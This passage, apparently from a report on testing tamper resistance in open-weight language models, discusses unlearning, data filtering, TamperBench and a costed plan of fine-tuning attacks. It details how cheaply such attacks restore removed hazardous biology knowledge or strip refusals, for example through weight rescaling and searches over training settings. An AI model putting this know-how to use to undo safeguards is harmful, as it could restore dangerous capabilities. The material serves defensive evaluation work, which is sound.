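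The rescaled model gives the same answers and contains the same information, but each training step affects it differently. The table shows the results of 293 steps of fine-tuning on WMDP-Bio. Values are averages over three runs, except in the second column, which shows a median.

| Model | Steps to reach 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions |
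|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, $\alpha=1/24$ | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, $\alpha=8$ | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling the filtered model's weights made it learn the training questions as fast as the unfiltered model, and rescaling the unfiltered model's weights made it slower than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once evaluators account for rescaling. That goes further than the results support, because the unfiltered model still did 6 points better on held-out questions than the best filtered version. The attack was also short and used plain gradient descent, and other training algorithms may respond differently to rescaling. Still, a claim that recovering a capability takes a lot of training clearly needs its own search for fast attacks,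 including ones that rescale the weights first.

### Setting limits and testing hard within them

Qi and colleagues recommend the 15-minute burglary rating for safes as an example to follow. A buyer can tell that the rating does not cover an hour's work or an unusual tool. A developer can likewise limit a claim about fine-tuning by naming the data, training methods and compute it covers.

Within those limits, the attacks should be as strong as the evaluator can make them. Qi and colleagues advise adapting attacks to each defence, repeating them with different random seeds and measuring safety and utility in several ways. For example, they used a gentler attack on TAR because plots of the earlier training runs had shown the gradients exploding in the first few steps.

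They also warn against averages, such as the one that hid TAR's failure against LoRA. Of the 28 attacks in that average, 20 fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings, so the average mostly reflected one kind of attack.

Some recent claims are broader than the tests behind them. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that its method "effectively prevents the knowledge recovery" seen with ordinary unlearning. The attack was fine-tuning Zephyr-7B on up to 60 samples from the biology forget set. With 60 samples, WMDP-Bio accuracy reached 36% with the new method and 63% with NPO alone. This is a real improvement, but it only supports a claim about fine-tuning on up to 60 samples, and 36% is already 11 points above chance.

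*DETER* offers a better way to report how much training an attack requires. It counts the fine-tuning tokens an attacker needs to make a protected model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. For each model, it uses the learning rate and schedule that reach that level fastest, and it averages three runs. At about 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens to overcome filtering alone and 2.09 million, roughly 20 times as many, to overcome filtering combined with active suppression.

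The absolute numbers matter as much as the ratio. At the H100 rental price and efficiency assumed earlier, 2.09 million tokens would cost about 4 cents for a model of this size. The result is promising as a comparison between methods, particularly because the ratio grew with model size, but it does not show that an attack on a released model would be expensive.

### TamperBench, a search for the worst case

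TamperBench is the most complete worked design for testing a safeguard within stated limits. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer, against nine attacks. Eight attacks involved fine-tuning, and they tried 40 settings of each on every model, for a total of 6,720 runs. The ninth attack altered the numerical encoding of the prompt and took seven to eight times as much computation per run as fine-tuning, so they used only one published setting.

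The search varied the learning rate (by a factor of 1,000), the maximum number of training steps (from 16 to 1,024), the learning-rate schedule and the prompt template. An automated judge scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful version that stayed within their 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy. All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74.

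Without the limit on utility loss, the search picked a version of Qwen3-8B whose MMLU-Pro score had dropped from 59% to 18%. However, the limit depends on each model's score before the attack. The TAR model scored only 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, so an attacked version could pass with just over 16%. Evaluators should therefore also compare the attacked model's utility with that of the undefended model.

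The benchmark also shows that a report can be accurate but very misleading if it gives only the result of a weak attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned the Booster defence against an attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, harmfulness after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of the two defences they tuned this way.

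TamperBench mainly tests refusal, which it lists as a limitation. Its harmful training data is 1,350 requests with compliant answers, which can teach a model to comply but not to understand virology. A model that never learned the subject might comply with every request and get the biology wrong. High TamperBench scores are therefore weak evidence about whether data filtering works.

The search over settings, the utility limit and the focus on the worst case also apply to knowledge removal, but the attack data and scoring have to change. An evaluator would need to train on biology papers for much longer and score the model on a test of biology knowledge, such as WMDP, which the toolkit already includes. The published settings also need more detail about data use. They list only one pass through the 1,350 examples, which takes 85 steps at a batch size of 16, but a run of 1,024 steps would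 go through the data about 12 times.

### A test plan for an invented release

Suppose a developer has used unlearning to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a 7-billion-parameter model and wants to claim that restoring it would take substantial resources. On the main test, the 1,076-question fill-in version of WMDP-Bio, the original model scores 46% and the unlearned model scores 26%.

The evaluator sets the rules before running anything. An attack succeeds if it raises accuracy on the biology questions to 36%, which recovers half of the accuracy lost to unlearning, and lowers the MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its starting value. A written mathematics test checks for damage that multiple-choice questions miss. The evaluator uses half of the biology questions to choose attack settings and the other half to judge success. Without this split, luck could look like recovery, since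 the best of 40 models that only guess would score about 29% on 538 questions.

The attacks are ordered from least to most expensive. The first ones require no training and use reworded prompts, example questions and 4-bit copies of the model. The table lists the fine-tuning attacks that follow, with costs that assume an H100 at $3.92 an hour running at 40% of its top speed.

| What the attacker has | Runs | Tokens per run | Total cost |
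|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia or general medical text | 20 | 10 million | $20 |
| 100 papers from the forget set | 40 | 2 million | $10 |
| The whole forget set, short runs to find good settings | 80 | 10 million | $90 |
| The whole forget set, best three settings with five seeds each | 15 | 300 million | $520 |
| The same, plus an expert who knows how the unlearning worked | 5 | 300 million | $170 |
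| 24 more seeds for the strongest setting | 24 | 300 million | $830 |
| Controls | 15 | up to 300 million | $350 |

The short runs cover both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The expert can look for weaknesses specific to the method, such as exploding gradients or rescaled weights. The extra seeds bring the strongest setting to 29 runs, enough to rule out a 10% success rate with 95% confidence if all 29 fail.

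The evaluation has three controls, each with five runs. The original model shows how much the attack improves scores when nothing is missing. A public filtered model of similar size shows roughly how quickly a model that lacks the subject learns it from the papers, although the filtered model's other training will differ. The last control is a copy treated with RMU, which is known to be easy to reverse. If a short attack fails on that copy, the attack code probably has a fault.

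The evaluator should publish accuracy before and after each attack, not only the gain. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, models barely changed by unlearning gained almost nothing from relearning because they had little to regain. A small gain therefore means something different for a model that starts at 26% accuracy than for one that starts at 46%.

If any attack succeeds, the claim has failed at that budget, and the evaluator uses the remaining money to find the cheapest attack that works. If none succeeds, testing ends when the table is complete. If accuracy is still rising at 300 million tokens, the evaluator either extends the longest runs or reports that the curve had not levelled off.

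Suppose no attack succeeds, and the best attacked model scores 33% on the held-back questions. The developer could then defend this sentence:

> We ran 184 fine-tuning attacks of up to 300 million tokens each on data that included our forget set, using about $1,650 of rented computing. Among the attacked models that kept at least 90% of their MMLU-Pro score, the highest-scoring one answered 33% of held-out biology questions correctly, compared with 26% before the attacks and 46% for the original model.

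The developer should add that the tests did not cover longer training, more sensitive data or a model that can look up papers. The dollar figure also excludes the cost of collecting data, because the evaluator gave the attacker the forget set. The claim "our model resists tampering" would omit all these limits.

The results would not support "the knowledge is absent" either, since the long attacks also teach the model the subject. To test that claim, the evaluator would need to separately train the model on some facts and ask it about independent ones. Even a good result would justify only "we found no sign that the knowledge remains", because the developer unlearned a finished model and has no copy retrained without the material for comparison.

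### Who can afford to test this way

The whole plan uses about 17 billion tokens and costs roughly $2,000 in computing, or perhaps $8,000 with less efficient software. Salaries would probably cost more, especially the expert's. With the same number of tokens, computing would cost about $20,000 for a model that uses 70 billion parameters per token and $290,000 for one that uses a trillion. A company that can train such a model can afford this, but most university groups can't.

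Outside researchers depend on donated computing. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, provided the cluster for TamperBench, but Hossain and colleagues still tested only two models above 8 billion parameters, with one or two attacks on each and 30 settings per attack. Casper and colleagues consider exhaustive testing too expensive for anyone, and say nobody yet knows which attack settings are essential and which are redundant.

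Running the cheap attacks first saves much of the money when a defence is weak. Fifteen training steps on five abstracts undid RMU, and an evaluator following this plan would have discovered that after spending about $30. The evaluator pays the full cost only if a model survives the early attacks, which is also when the developer has the most to gain from a credible result.

Outsiders may lack access as well as money. Anyone can download the released weights and repeat the attacks, but comparing the results with the original model requires weights that the developer may never have published. Developers who want others to check their claims should give trusted evaluators the original model, the forget set, and the attack code. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering tests, developers have an incentive to adopt superficial safeguards that do well on evaluations.
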